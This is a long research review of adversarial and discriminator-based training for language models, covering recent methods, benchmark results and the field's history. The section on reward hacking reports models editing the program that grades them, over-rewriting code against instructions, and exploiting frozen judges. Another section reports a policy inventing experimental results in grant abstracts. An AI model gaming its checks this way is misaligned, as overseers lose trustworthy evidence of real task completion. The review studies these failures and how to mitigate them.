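Three judges compared each pair of systems on only 50 test cases. A bigger weakness is that the comparison leaves out PPO and DPO, which Huang and colleagues tried but could not train reliably. Because SODA succeeded with DPO on chat answers, it is hard to know whether DPO was unsuitable for meetings or just needed more tuning. Huang and colleagues also tried a fixed reward model and a frozen discriminator, but the policy learned to exploit both until training collapsed. This supports the result of Ye and colleagues in a very different task.

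### Does the advantage grow with the model?

In Ye and colleagues' results, the lead of GAD, an adversarial method, over likelihood fine-tuning stayed nearly the same as the student models grew. For the Qwen students, it was 1.4 points at 3 billion parameters, 1.6 at 7 billion and 1.5 at 14 billion. For Llama, it was 0.5 at 3 billion and 0.6 at 8 billion. The lead varied more with model family than with size. If small networks had been the main problem, it should have grown with size.

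Smaller students benefited less. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.6 points higher with GAD than with fine-tuning, while a Llama student with 1 billion scored half a point lower.

They traced part of the difficulty to a mismatch between the two networks' objectives. The discriminator learns to separate the teacher's answer from the student's, but GRPO needs scores that show which of the student's eight answers is best. For a given average score, the discriminator's loss is lowest when all eight get the same score. GRPO then divides the differences between scores by the spread of the scores, so when the scores are nearly equal, tiny errors become large training signals. In one run, the scores were nearly equal in about 8.5 percent of the groups of eight answers.

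Cui and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the scores apart and then widened the larger gaps. With these changes, the 1-billion-parameter student scored 1.6 points higher than fine-tuning, so its earlier loss to fine-tuning came at least partly from the training method, not just from its size.

Making only the discriminator larger didn't help either. When Ye and colleagues paired a 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator, the student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8.

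Pretraining, along with better training methods, made adversarial imitation workable, but little evidence suggests that further scale widens its lead. The largest student in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. SODA predicts that its own shortcut will weaken at around 72 billion parameters, because a student that strong will sometimes answer as well as its teacher, so its old answers will no longer be reliable examples of what to avoid. A discriminator that keeps learning might be more useful at that scale, but it would also have to detect much subtler differences.

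## Can a discriminator replace or supplement an answer checker?

Verifiable rewards work for arithmetic, many other mathematics problems and code that comes with tests. Nobody has an automatic check for literature reviews, experimental protocols or poems, but good examples of all three are easy to find. Since 2025, several teams have used a discriminator to turn such examples into a reward. Some wanted to replace the checker, while others kept it and used the discriminator to score qualities the checker doesn't measure.

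### When the examples leave out the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but most human examples contain only the answer. A popular reply on a question-and-answer site seldom records how its writer arrived at it. To train a reasoning model on such an answer a by likelihood, a developer needs the probability

π(a | question) = Σ π(z, a | question), summed over every possible reasoning text z.

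Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, point out that this sum has far too many terms to compute.

Language models can compute a text's probability only when they have the whole text. This weakens the argument of Alvarez-Melis and colleagues that language models don't need an adversary because they can compute the probability of any text. The policy writes some reasoning and an answer, and the discriminator scores the answer without needing a probability, as with images.

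Developers can keep using likelihood in at least three ways. They can fine-tune the model on the expert answers alone, which teaches it to answer without reasoning. They can have the model invent reasoning for each expert answer and then train it on both. Or they can reward whatever reasoning makes the expert's answer more probable. Cai and colleagues compared all three with an adversarial method.

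### RARO

The RARO method shows the discriminator two answers to the same question, one from the expert and one from the policy. The discriminator either picks the answer it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. If the pick is correct, the discriminator receives a reward of 1. If it is wrong, the policy does. After a tie, each receives a fixed reward. In the mathematics experiments, tie rewards of 0.55 for the discriminator and 0.6 for the policy worked well.

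Once the policy's answers are nearly as good as the expert's, an ordinary discriminator can only guess, which makes the policy's reward random. To deal with this, RARO lets the discriminator call a tie. Guessing gives the discriminator an average reward of 0.5, and it does better to call a tie whenever it is less than 55 percent sure which answer is the expert's. The policy then gets a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1.

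One language model both answers and judges, and it reasons before doing either. The training data were puzzles that require making 24 from four numbers, general mathematics problems, and poems. The table shows accuracy in percent for the puzzles and mathematics problems, and how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

| | Puzzles, 1.5 billion parameters | Mathematics, 1.5 billion | Mathematics, 7 billion | Poems, 7 billion |
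|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 29.6 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 40.7 | 35.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on invented reasoning | 12.5 | 34.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| Rewarding reasoning that makes the expert's answer probable | 2.2 | 37.7 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Verifiable reward | 57.7 | 50.9 | 66.2 | – |

RARO beat every method that works without a checker, but it did worse than training with one. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 3.3 points lower on the puzzles and 9.6 points lower on mathematics. Checking that four numbers make 24 is much easier than finding the right combination, whereas checking a mathematics answer often means solving the problem. The result fits the idea that a learned reward helps most when judging an answer is easier than writing one.

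RARO also had more help on mathematics than "no checker" suggests. Its discriminator is given the expert's answer and the policy's, unlabeled, and should return a tie if they are identical, so the pair works a little like an answer key. Poems have no single right answer, so they are a better test of what the method is for, and RARO beat fine-tuning on them by a large margin.

Cai and colleagues removed the parts of RARO one at a time, using the smaller model on mathematics. Accuracy fell from 41.3% to 38.6% when the discriminator could not declare a tie, to 36.9% when it judged one answer at a time, and to 35.9% when it judged without reasoning first. Removing the replay buffer, a store of old answers that supplies half of the discriminator's comparisons, caused the largest drop, to 35.4%, which was no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Without the buffer, the policy cycled through the same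 few tricks, because the discriminator stopped recognizing each one after the policy stopped using it.

Even with the full method, the model learned more slowly than it did with an answer checker, and on poems the rewards fluctuated throughout training. The discriminator wrote reasons for its choices, but nobody could extract a stable set of standards from them.

### Scoring the steps of an argument

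A checker usually gives one verdict on the final answer, which doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces R-AIRL, which is meant to reward the reasoning itself and requires demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. Its discriminator scores every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one, and the reward is log D − log(1 − D), as in AIRL. Unlike AIRL's discriminator, it doesn't contain the policy's own probability.

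R-AIRL treats the policy's reasoning as good if it reaches the expert's answer and as bad if it doesn't. The bad examples also include expert reasoning into which the researchers inserted errors. If the method simply treated expert text as good and the policy's text as bad, the discriminator could learn to recognise the expert's style. Comparing final answers with the expert's is a simple form of answer checking, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as verifier-free. This comparison would be hard to make for an essay.

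R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, though this compares the best of three R-AIRL results, one for each spacing, with a single fine-tuning result. Scoring only the last token was usually best. On school mathematics, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters reached 85.8 percent this way, compared with 70.1 percent after fine-tuning. With a score for every token, it reached only 38.4 percent, because the discriminator's many small mistakes added noise to the reward. Dense rewards therefore don't always help, although they had helped ScratchGAN.

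Fanconi and colleagues also tested the reward after training, which earlier work on text had mostly not done. They had a model write 16 solutions to each problem and used the learned reward to pick one. This beat a random pick in 26 of 27 settings. The reward also carried over to other models and subjects. In all 18 combinations they tried, reward models built on Llama or Qwen3 improved the choice among solutions written by Qwen2.5. For instance, one trained on medical questions helped with school mathematics.

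They also changed one number or operator in a correct solution and looked for where the reward fell most sharply. When the reward scored every token, the sharpest fall was within one token of the error in 48 to 66 percent of cases, compared with about 12 percent by chance. The training data also contained inserted errors, which may have made this test easier.

In *AIRL-S*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) kept AIRL's discriminator in its original form and applied it to whole steps of reasoning. They added the learned reward to an ordinary verifiable reward, in which a checker scores the final answer. The demonstrations in their main experiments were the policy's own solutions rather than an expert's, and a checker kept only those that reached the right answer. AIRL-S raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on eight mathematics, science and programming benchmarks from 48.9 to 57.5. That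 comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the discriminator and how much from the checker, though Jin and colleagues report that a balanced mix of the two rewards worked well.

### A guard against reward hacking

A checker can be correct and still miss much of what people care about. A model told to fix a bug may rewrite the whole function, leaving code that passes the tests but that the programmer no longer recognises. Worse, the model may find a way to pass the tests without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

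Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, introduced VARL, which multiplies the two signals:

reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × D.

When the reward is the checker's score (0 or 1) multiplied by the discriminator's output D, wrong answers get zero and right answers get more if they resemble the demonstrations. Multiplying by log D instead would give right answers a negative reward and leave wrong ones at zero, so the policy would maximize its reward by answering incorrectly. D also stays between 0 and 1, which keeps a single odd answer from dominating an update.

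VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent on Python programs with human-written fixes, about as much as training on the tests alone. Its edits stayed close in size to the human fixes, whereas training on the tests alone produced wholesale rewrites, even though the prompt forbade them.

In a second task, models wrote short stories, and a language model's preference replaced the checker. Training on that preference alone gave more than half the stories an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of human stories. VARL kept the tones much closer to the human mix, but its stories won slightly less often. The discriminator read a short description of each story instead of the full text. When it read the full text, it relied mostly on length, and the length of the policy's stories fluctuated wildly.

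The clearest test of reward hacking was Countdown-Code, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model can also edit the program that grades it. With the verifiable reward alone, the model learned to edit the grader more than 96 percent of the time, even with a KL penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. Damani and colleagues explain that the penalty applies to each token, and a cheating answer reuses most of the usual tokens, so its penalty is small. With VARL, the model edited the grader 1 percent of the time, and the share of puzzles it really solved rose from 20 to 60 percent.

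The formula for the best discriminator, p / (p + q), shows why cheating scored lower as it became more common. About 10 percent of the demonstrations in this test also cheated. Suppose the discriminator's only input is whether an answer cheats, and half of the policy's passing answers do. A cheating answer then scores 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and an honest one scores 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. If cheating spreads to 96 percent of passing answers, the score for cheating falls to 0.09 and the score for honesty rises to 0.96. In the experiment, cheating rose early in training and then quickly died out.

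A discriminator can discourage only behaviour that is more common in the policy's output than in the demonstrations. By the same arithmetic, once cheating is equally common in both, cheating and honest answers both score 0.5.

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in a program that plays chords to a live melody. Reinforcement learning rewarded the policy for chords that fit the melody, and the policy learned to repeat a few safe ones. One musician complained that such a system "just keeps giving me the same two chords". The paper's method, GAPT, adds a discriminator that compares the policy's chord sequences with real ones.

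In the table, harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord. Variety is the estimated number of distinct patterns in the output.

| | Harmony | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without a discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Real accompaniments | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety without making the harmony worse. Twelve experienced musicians also rated GAPT above an earlier reinforcement-learning system for how fast it adapted and how much control they felt they had. The earlier system was trained on less data and had no entropy bonus, so the table is the fairer comparison.

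In GAPT, the discriminator was useful as one part of the reward, when given the right weight. The system still needed several hand-written rules, such as a penalty for long silences. When the team removed them all, the policy exploited the reward in a new way and produced invalid chord sequences, despite the discriminator. Doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward lowered harmony to 0.456.

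### RAL: reference answers as the only reward

Damani and colleagues also tried training on the discriminator's score alone. The model's bug fixes stayed small, but its accuracy didn't improve. Damani's team concluded that style is easier to learn from examples than correctness. Three months later, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues at the company Edison Scientific reported the opposite on other tasks in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026). They call their method reinforced adversarial learning, or RAL.

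| | Examples it learns from | Answer checking during training |
|---|---|---|
| RARO | Final answers | None |
| RAL | Final answers | None |
| R-AIRL | Reasoning and final answers | Compares answers with the expert's to label the discriminator's data |
| AIRL-S | Reasoning that led to a right answer, often the policy's own | Selects the examples and supplies part of the reward |
| VARL | Final answers or texts | Decides whether an answer earns anything |

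RAL resembles GAIL more than AIRL, and its loop is simple:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, with reasoning before each one.
2. The discriminator, a separate language model, reads the prompt and one answer but never the reasoning. It outputs one letter, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The probability it gives to A is D.
3. GRPO trains the policy with D as the reward. Answers in the wrong format earn zero.
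4. The discriminator trains on the new answers and on the reference answers to the same prompts.

TextGAIL had a similar loop, but it also trained the policy directly on human texts. For a reasoning model, those texts would have to include the reasoning.

RAL has three safeguards against instability. The first, an update gate, skips the discriminator's training step while its recent accuracy is above a threshold, 75 percent in most of the experiments. After at most 50 skipped steps, the discriminator trains anyway. The gate stops the discriminator from becoming so much stronger than the policy that every answer scores near zero. GAPT has a similar gate, which trains the discriminator only after the policy's recent output has scored about 0.63 or more.

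The other two safeguards appear only in RAL's largest experiment. One is a replay buffer, which draws a third of the discriminator's training examples from the last 500 batches. The other is an averaged discriminator, which uses two copies. The first trains normally, and the second, which computes the rewards, moves 0.5 percent of the way towards the first at each update. A sudden change in the first copy therefore takes about 138 updates to have half its effect on the reward, which gives the policy a steadier target.

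### RAL on tasks with known answers

Bou and colleagues first chose three tasks that have an answer checker, and used the checkers only to measure the results. In the first task, the model multiplies two four-digit numbers. The second is a version of Countdown-Code. In the third, the model reads a text code for a molecule and writes its chemical formula, so that "CCO", the code for ethanol, becomes C2H6O. The policies had 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The larger discriminators had 4 billion parameters for multiplication and 32 billion for the other two tasks.

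| | Multiplication, accuracy | Countdown-Code, average reward | Chemical formulas, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Verifiable reward | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Verifiable reward × D, as in VARL | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, discriminator the same size as the policy | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, larger discriminator | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |

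With a large enough discriminator, RAL did as well as training on the true reward. Its leads on multiplication and Countdown-Code are within the margin of error, and it trained for longer than the methods it was compared with. RAL clearly outperformed the verifiable reward on chemical formulas.

A learned reward can work better than the true one because it gives partial credit. If all eight answers in a GRPO group are wrong, a checker gives each one zero and the policy learns nothing. A discriminator might give 0.1 to a formula that is wildly wrong and 0.4 to one that is off by a single hydrogen atom, and that difference moves the policy toward the closer formula. Bou and colleagues found that far more groups produced a learning signal under RAL. In multiplication, the discriminator also tended to score answers higher when they were numerically closer to the true product.

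These tasks suit a discriminator unusually well. A number has almost no style, so correctness is nearly the only thing that separates a reference answer from a generated one. For Countdown-Code, the discriminator's prompt also states the rules for a valid solution and whether the policy has edited the grader. GPT-5.5 generated the references, and the researchers used a program to remove the wrong ones, so RAL still relied on a checker to prepare the data, though not during training.

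The comparison with fine-tuning also needs care, because the fine-tuned models learned to answer without reasoning first. A small model can't multiply four-digit numbers that way, which explains the score of 0.005. The result shows the value of letting the model reason, which reinforcement learning with a checker shows just as well. On chemical formulas, where a model can read off the answer more or less directly, fine-tuning beat RAL by 13 points without a discriminator.

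The disagreement with VARL about training on the discriminator alone remains. VARL used a discriminator the same size as the policy, as did RAL's weak version in Countdown-Code. Size is unlikely to fully explain the bug-fixing results, though. A discriminator can check an arithmetic expression by working it out, but to recognise a correct program it has to predict how the program will behave on every test.

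### RAL on scientific writing

In the next experiment, the policy had to write an abstract for a research paper with no topic given, a task that has no right answer. All 5,000 reference abstracts came from medicine and biology. RAL's policy learned the subject from the reward alone. By the end of training, nearly all of its abstracts were biomedical, and they were about as varied as at the start.

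For comparison, Bou and colleagues trained the same policy against a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku was given a real and a generated abstract side by side, with a prompt that named the field, and picked which one was real. The policy's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, a topic outside medicine. Haiku kept accepting them as real because it judged each abstract separately and couldn't detect the repetition. A discriminator that keeps training would soon learn that abstracts about oysters are almost always fake.

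Haiku had never trained on the reference abstracts, so the experiment changes two things at once. A discriminator trained on them and then frozen would have been a closer comparison. Ye et al. and Huang et al. had already tried frozen discriminators on chat answers and meetings, and their policies exploited them too.

In the largest experiment, the policy had 32 billion parameters and the discriminator had 235 billion. The policy wrote grant abstracts for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from the title alone. Evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title and tried to pick out the generated one, which they would get wrong half the time by guessing.

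| | Biomedical experts fooled | Language models fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| The policy before training | 44% | at most 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 4% |
| RAL | 55% | 35% |

The experts could not tell RAL's abstracts from real ones. The margin of error is about 9 points, so RAL's lead over the commercial models is more certain than its gain over the untrained policy. The commercial models had no NIH abstracts to train on. Fine-tuning did, which makes it a more relevant comparison, but the human evaluation didn't include it. The five language models were much harder to fool than the experts, so RAL's abstracts still differed from real ones in ways the experts missed.

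A generated abstract can look real without being good. One abstract fooled all five language models and most of the experts. It described a mouse experiment in which a new treatment for kidney injury outperformed a leading drug, but the policy had seen only a title, so it had no results to report. Real grant abstracts cite preliminary findings, so a policy that imitates them learns to cite findings whether or not they exist. Bou and colleagues propose giving both networks real results.

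Training also remained uneven. The discriminator's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered as the policy found new ways to fool it, though it could still recognise the old ones. The share of evaluators fooled also rose and fell, so the outcome depends partly on when training stops.

### The older explanations in light of these results

Instability was an obstacle, but researchers had the main remedies, balanced updates and replayed samples, years before they used them on large language models. The newer methods balance the updates automatically, using a gate instead of a schedule tuned by trial and error. Cai and colleagues, Damani and colleagues, and Bou and colleagues all still report instability, mainly on open-ended writing.

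The small discriminators of 2016 to 2019 now look like a more important cause than the distillation experiments suggested. When Bou and colleagues enlarged only the discriminator, results improved on all three tasks with known answers. When Ye and colleagues did the same with a 3-billion-parameter student, its score fell. The tasks may explain the difference, because a stronger discriminator can get better at detecting mannerisms in chat, while in arithmetic there is little to detect except errors. RAL's gate may also have kept the larger discriminators from becoming too strong for the policy.

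Likelihood training was such a strong rival in the early experiments partly because the models wrote single sentences with no hidden reasoning. Likelihood training could therefore use everything in the data, and a discriminator had nothing to add. A discriminator's advantage is largest when the examples show a result but not the work behind it, and when recognising a good result is easier than producing one. There were few text tasks of that kind until models could reason at length before answering.

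## How much was fashion, incentives and tooling?

Colleagues, reviewers and the available software influence which methods researchers choose, so a method can fall out of use for reasons that have little to do with how well it works. This explains what happened to adversarial imitation only if researchers abandoned the method before the evidence justified it, or didn't act on favourable evidence that appeared later. Social influences also add little to the explanation if the experiments alone would have led researchers to the same choice.

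Researchers who gave up on text GANs after the comparisons of 2018 to 2020 were following the evidence. It is harder to explain why few teams trained a discriminator alongside a large language model until late 2025, even though *ColdGANs* and *TextGAIL* had reported gains with pretrained networks in 2020 and 2021.

### The 2017 dispute over a text GAN

The best-known attack on text GANs came before any of those comparisons. On 31 May 2017, Rajeswar and colleagues, most of them at the Montreal institute MILA, posted "Adversarial Generation of Natural Language", in which the discriminator takes the generator's word probabilities directly as input. Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher at Bar-Ilan University, responded with a 3,500-word "adversarial review".

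Synced's *Deep Learning Paper Sparks Online Feud!* (2017) describes Goldberg's complaints about a paper on adversarial text generation. He thought its title claimed far too much and proposed one beginning "A Slightly Better Trick for Adversarial Training of Short Discrete Sequences". He also doubted that the method suited language. The evaluation relied partly on artificial grammars, which produced sentences such as "what everything they take everything away from". He worried that later researchers would have to cite the paper anyway because it came from a famous laboratory.

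Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, replied that communities need time to develop a common language, and that posting papers online before review is more efficient than traditional publishing. Neither point supported the paper's results. François Chollet, a Google researcher, blamed "poor incentives" for researchers publishing half-finished papers to be first. Fernando Pereira, a Google vice-president, wrote a satirical reply, *A (computational) linguistic farce in three acts* (2017). He pointed out that the field's older standard tasks weren't much like real language either, and compared toy language problems to the Atari games that had helped reinforcement learning. But he agreed that there were few sensible ways to evaluate text GANs.

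The paper's claims were more modest than its title. In the abstract, published at a workshop that August, Rajeswar and colleagues concede that adversarial text generation still "lag[s] far behind likelihood based methods".

Ehud Reiter, who had worked on text generation since long before neural networks took over, made a broader complaint in *Response to Goldberg's Blog on Deep Learning for NLG*. He described a talk at a leading conference in 2016 by a speaker whose team had evaluated their system only with BLEU and had trained it partly on the output of somebody else's hand-written program. The speaker also didn't know the earlier work on the problem, and Reiter thought the texts looked worse than those of 15 years before. These criticisms applied to neural text generation in general, including likelihood-trained models, which still went on to dominate. A loss of credibility therefore can't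 by itself explain why adversarial models didn't.

Goldberg's post reached at least one reviewer. *Towards Text Generation with Adversarially Learned Neural Outlines*, by Subramanian, Rajeswar and colleagues (2018), combined the two kinds of training. A GAN produces a vector that outlines a sentence, and a separately trained decoder turns the vector into words. Four members of the team had worked on the paper that Goldberg attacked. In the published NIPS reviews, one reviewer linked to Goldberg's post and called the new paper's evaluation "quite borked". The reviewer argued that a sentence about a yellow banana is no better than one about a purple banana just because it is more common. Another reviewer also found the claims poorly supported but raised the score after the team added a human evaluation. A third found the results convincing, and NIPS accepted the paper.

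One accepted paper is weak evidence, especially since NIPS published reviews only for papers it accepted. If Goldberg's post helped get others rejected, the public record wouldn't show it. But the work continued after the post, with LeakGAN, MaskGAN, ScratchGAN and both 2018 papers that applied IRL to text. When researchers later improved the evaluation, as Goldberg had demanded, likelihood training did better. The experiments alone would have led to the same decline, perhaps a little later.

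### What shared benchmarks hid

The field compared its methods with tools such as *Texygen*, a platform that combined evaluation measures with ready-made implementations of six text GANs and one likelihood-trained baseline. Zhu and colleagues built it partly because researchers weren't obliged to publish their code, which made results hard to reproduce. They also suspected that some published models merely gave up variety to gain quality.

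Texygen already reported bad results for GANs. It trained the models on 10,000 image captions, and one GAN, which used Gumbel-softmax, never produced a meaningful sentence. Of the remaining six models, the likelihood-trained one repeated itself least on every version of Self-BLEU. The evidence against GANs was even clearer on EmbSim, which compares how words relate to one another in real and generated text. Every GAN got its best score during likelihood pretraining, and once adversarial training began, LeakGAN kept its score but the others got worse.

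The shared benchmark included likelihood training, and in February 2018 its published results already showed that adversarial training often did harm. But nobody in the field had a reason to strengthen the likelihood baseline. The 2018 IRL paper by Shi and colleagues repeated the oracle score that *SeqGAN* had reported for likelihood training in 2016. Guo and colleagues had lowered the sampling temperature for LeakGAN. When Caccia and colleagues also lowered it for models trained by likelihood, those models beat every published score.

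Changing the temperature is easy, so the delay probably had more to do with incentives than with difficulty. Researchers can publish a new method, but they can usually publish a better-tuned baseline only if it overturns an earlier result. This is an inference, but it fits Chollet's complaint and the pattern of the published tables. For about two years, the habit of reusing old baselines made adversarial methods look better than they were and probably kept people working on them longer.

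The choice of benchmark tasks could also have hurt adversarial methods. A researcher who knew only the results on captions and single news sentences, where a discriminator has little to add, might have dismissed adversarial training for every kind of text. But better tasks were hard to find before models could reason at length.

### Two research communities

Researchers who worked on robots and simulated bodies developed IRL and GAIL, while language processing researchers worked on text generation. If the two groups seldom read each other's work, useful techniques might not have spread between them. Citation counts would be the best way to check whether the groups read each other. Without those counts, a divide is only an inference from where each group keeps its software.

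Software for generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a closely related method, is available, but in libraries that a chatbot developer would have little reason to open. Stable Baselines, an older collection of reinforcement-learning algorithms for simulated environments, includes GAIL. TorchRL, a general reinforcement-learning library, has a ready-made GAIL loss in PyTorch's documentation. The imitation library offers a full GAIL trainer, whose example learns from recorded runs in a simulated environment.

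Ideas moved quickly between reinforcement learning and language research. *SeqGAN* appeared in the same year as GAIL, and Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke tried a version of AIRL on film dialogue a year after Fu and colleagues introduced it. RLHF went from simulated robots to text in two years, so a divide between the two communities is unlikely to have stopped AIRL.

Fashion, incentives and tooling may have delayed some fixes, such as the store of older samples that Peng and colleagues used in 2021 and that was applied to large language models only in 2025 and 2026. But few language researchers were training discriminators in between, so few needed the fix. The delay could as easily be a result of the neglect of adversarial methods as a cause of it.

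### Abandoned or beaten?

The best-developed argument that researchers dropped a working method is about image generation. In *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*, Gwern argued around the end of 2022 that nobody had shown that image GANs scale worse than diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Gwern found that the evidence for instability, the usual explanation for the decline of GANs, came mostly from old designs trained on small datasets.

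Two larger experiments suggested the opposite. BigGAN, a large image GAN from 2018, became more stable when its training set grew from about a million images to about 300 million. In 2020 a volunteer group that included Gwern trained BigGAN and another GAN on a mixture of about 110 million images, and neither run broke down. Andrew Brock, who led the work on BigGAN, told Gwern that no technical problem had prevented a successor and that he had become more interested in other questions. Gwern attributed the decline of GANs mainly to such accidents and to fashion.

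This is good evidence that image GANs can stay stable as they grow, but much weaker evidence that they would have kept up with diffusion models. The volunteers' pictures were poor, which Gwern attributes to a software bug, too little training and, for the second GAN, a design too restricted for such varied images. Gwern also conceded that diffusion models produced better pictures at the time. Gwern asked other researchers about failed large runs and heard of none, but people often keep quiet about failures.

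Text GANs never had the kind of lead that image GANs had. In 2018, when BigGAN's images astonished people, text GANs were losing to likelihood-trained networks of about the same size. The text GANs of that period had therefore already been beaten when researchers abandoned them.

Gwern's point about scale is more relevant. The early text GANs were so small, and trained on so little data, that a likelihood-trained model of the same size with the same data wouldn't look impressive today either. They may never have been capable of writing well. On this view, a discriminator is more useful later in training, to improve a model that likelihood training has already made fluent. The recent distillation results and the success of RAL fit this view, since all of those systems start from a pretrained model.

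Developers could have tried this several years earlier. By 2021 they had large pretrained models, policy gradients that worked on them and a demonstration in *TextGAIL*, which is the best candidate for favourable evidence that went unused. Even so, the neglect wasn't unreasonable. *TextGAIL* was small and its results were mixed, while RLHF had already done well on summaries, so a team that could do only one large training run had good reason to choose RLHF. The technical record doesn't explain as well why hardly anyone ran a cheap, medium-sized test in the meantime. Fashion may well have played a part, though nobody has documented it.

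Ian Goodfellow, who invented GANs, gives a more technical explanation for their decline in an interview, *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (Bauman, 2025). He recalls that when he proposed the idea to fellow students in 2014, they objected that training one network was hard enough without training a second inside the loop. He now considers this a fair objection and "a lot of why" GANs are no longer the leading method. Image researchers eventually found approaches that didn't need the extra network. He adds that GANs stayed popular for at least five years, longer than expected, and that many image systems still use adversarial training as one component.

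Training a second network is a burden, but developers accept it if the benefit is large enough. PPO, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, usually trains a second network to predict future reward. DeepSeek's GRPO later dropped that network and became very popular. The extra network doesn't rule a method out, but it gives people a reason to switch once something simpler works as well. Similarly, in distillation, *SODA* matched adversarial training in a tenth of the time. Fashion isn't needed to explain why people prefer the simpler method in such cases.

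### What the software supports

Existing code strongly influences what people try. Goodfellow got the first GAN running in about an hour by copying most of the code from an earlier project. In Bauman's interview, he says that the old project's settings happened to work on the first attempt, and that many ideas need dozens of tries.

Hugging Face's *TRL* is one of the best-known free libraries for fine-tuning language models. In mid-2026 its documentation listed 16 trainers: one for supervised fine-tuning, two for reward models, two for distillation, and the rest for learning from preferences or rewards, including verifiable rewards. None of them trained a discriminator. The library's *Paper Index*, which covers about 70 papers and posts that TRL supports, didn't include GAIL, AIRL or any other method with a learned discriminator. One paper in the index has "Adversarial Regularizer" in its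 title, but TRL implements it as DPO plus a small amount of likelihood training.

The documentation of other libraries is similar. OpenRLHF offers PPO, GRPO and two other policy-gradient methods, as well as supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training. Tunix's *Algorithms* lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO, PPO, GRPO and variants of these. An older version of verl comes closest to an adversarial method, with a recipe for SPIN. The original SPIN uses demonstrations as the preferred answers, but verl's recipe ranks the model's own answers with a reward, such as a rule for marking mathematics problems, and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO.

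Missing software did not hold adversarial methods back in the early period, since they had the better tools just as they were losing. In 2018 *Texygen* let anyone train six text GANs through a single interface, whereas TRL's RLHF guides date only from the end of 2022 onward.

The tooling gap is also small for a capable team. TRL's GRPO trainer accepts custom reward functions, so a discriminator can provide the score. The developer then has to add a step that retrains the discriminator on new answers, and keep the two networks in balance. Ye and colleagues built adversarial distillation without an off-the-shelf trainer. They seem to have adapted verl, because in *GAD github*, an unofficial copy of the instructions for their code, users switch to a particular version of verl before testing a model. Baseten, which sells computing for AI models, reports in *Distillation without the dark* that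 it replicated the method on a 4-billion-parameter student with eight graphics processors.

Libraries also tend to follow demand. TRL's index includes methods published as recently as June 2026, so its maintainers can add a new one within months when they see a use for it. The lack of an adversarial trainer therefore looks more like a result of low interest than its original cause, though it can still keep interest low. A developer can try DPO by changing a few settings and have a result the next day, but to try a discriminator they first have to write and debug a training loop. If the run then fails, it's hard to tell whether the method or the new code caused the failure.

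## What did value learning lose?

For most developers, adversarial imitation was only one possible way to train a model. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, hoped to use the IRL behind it for a larger goal called value learning, in which AI systems infer what people want from what people do.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published an early IRL algorithm in 2000. It picks the reward that most clearly sets the observed behaviour apart from the alternatives, according to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) says researchers prefer learning a reward to copying a policy when the system has to outperform people, work in new environments or be interpretable.

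A maze experiment by Fu and colleagues shows the appeal of AIRL. A simulated point learned to reach a goal by going left around a wall. The researchers then changed the maze so that the only way around was on the right. Policies that copied the old route ran into the wall. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently, because that reward was high near the goal and depended little on the route.

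Researchers also wanted the system to remain unsure about the reward. In the game that *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines, a human and a robot receive the same payoff, which depends on parameters that only the human can observe. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found a much faster way to solve such games. This let them solve larger games, in which the human chose actions to teach the robot and the robot interpreted them as teaching.

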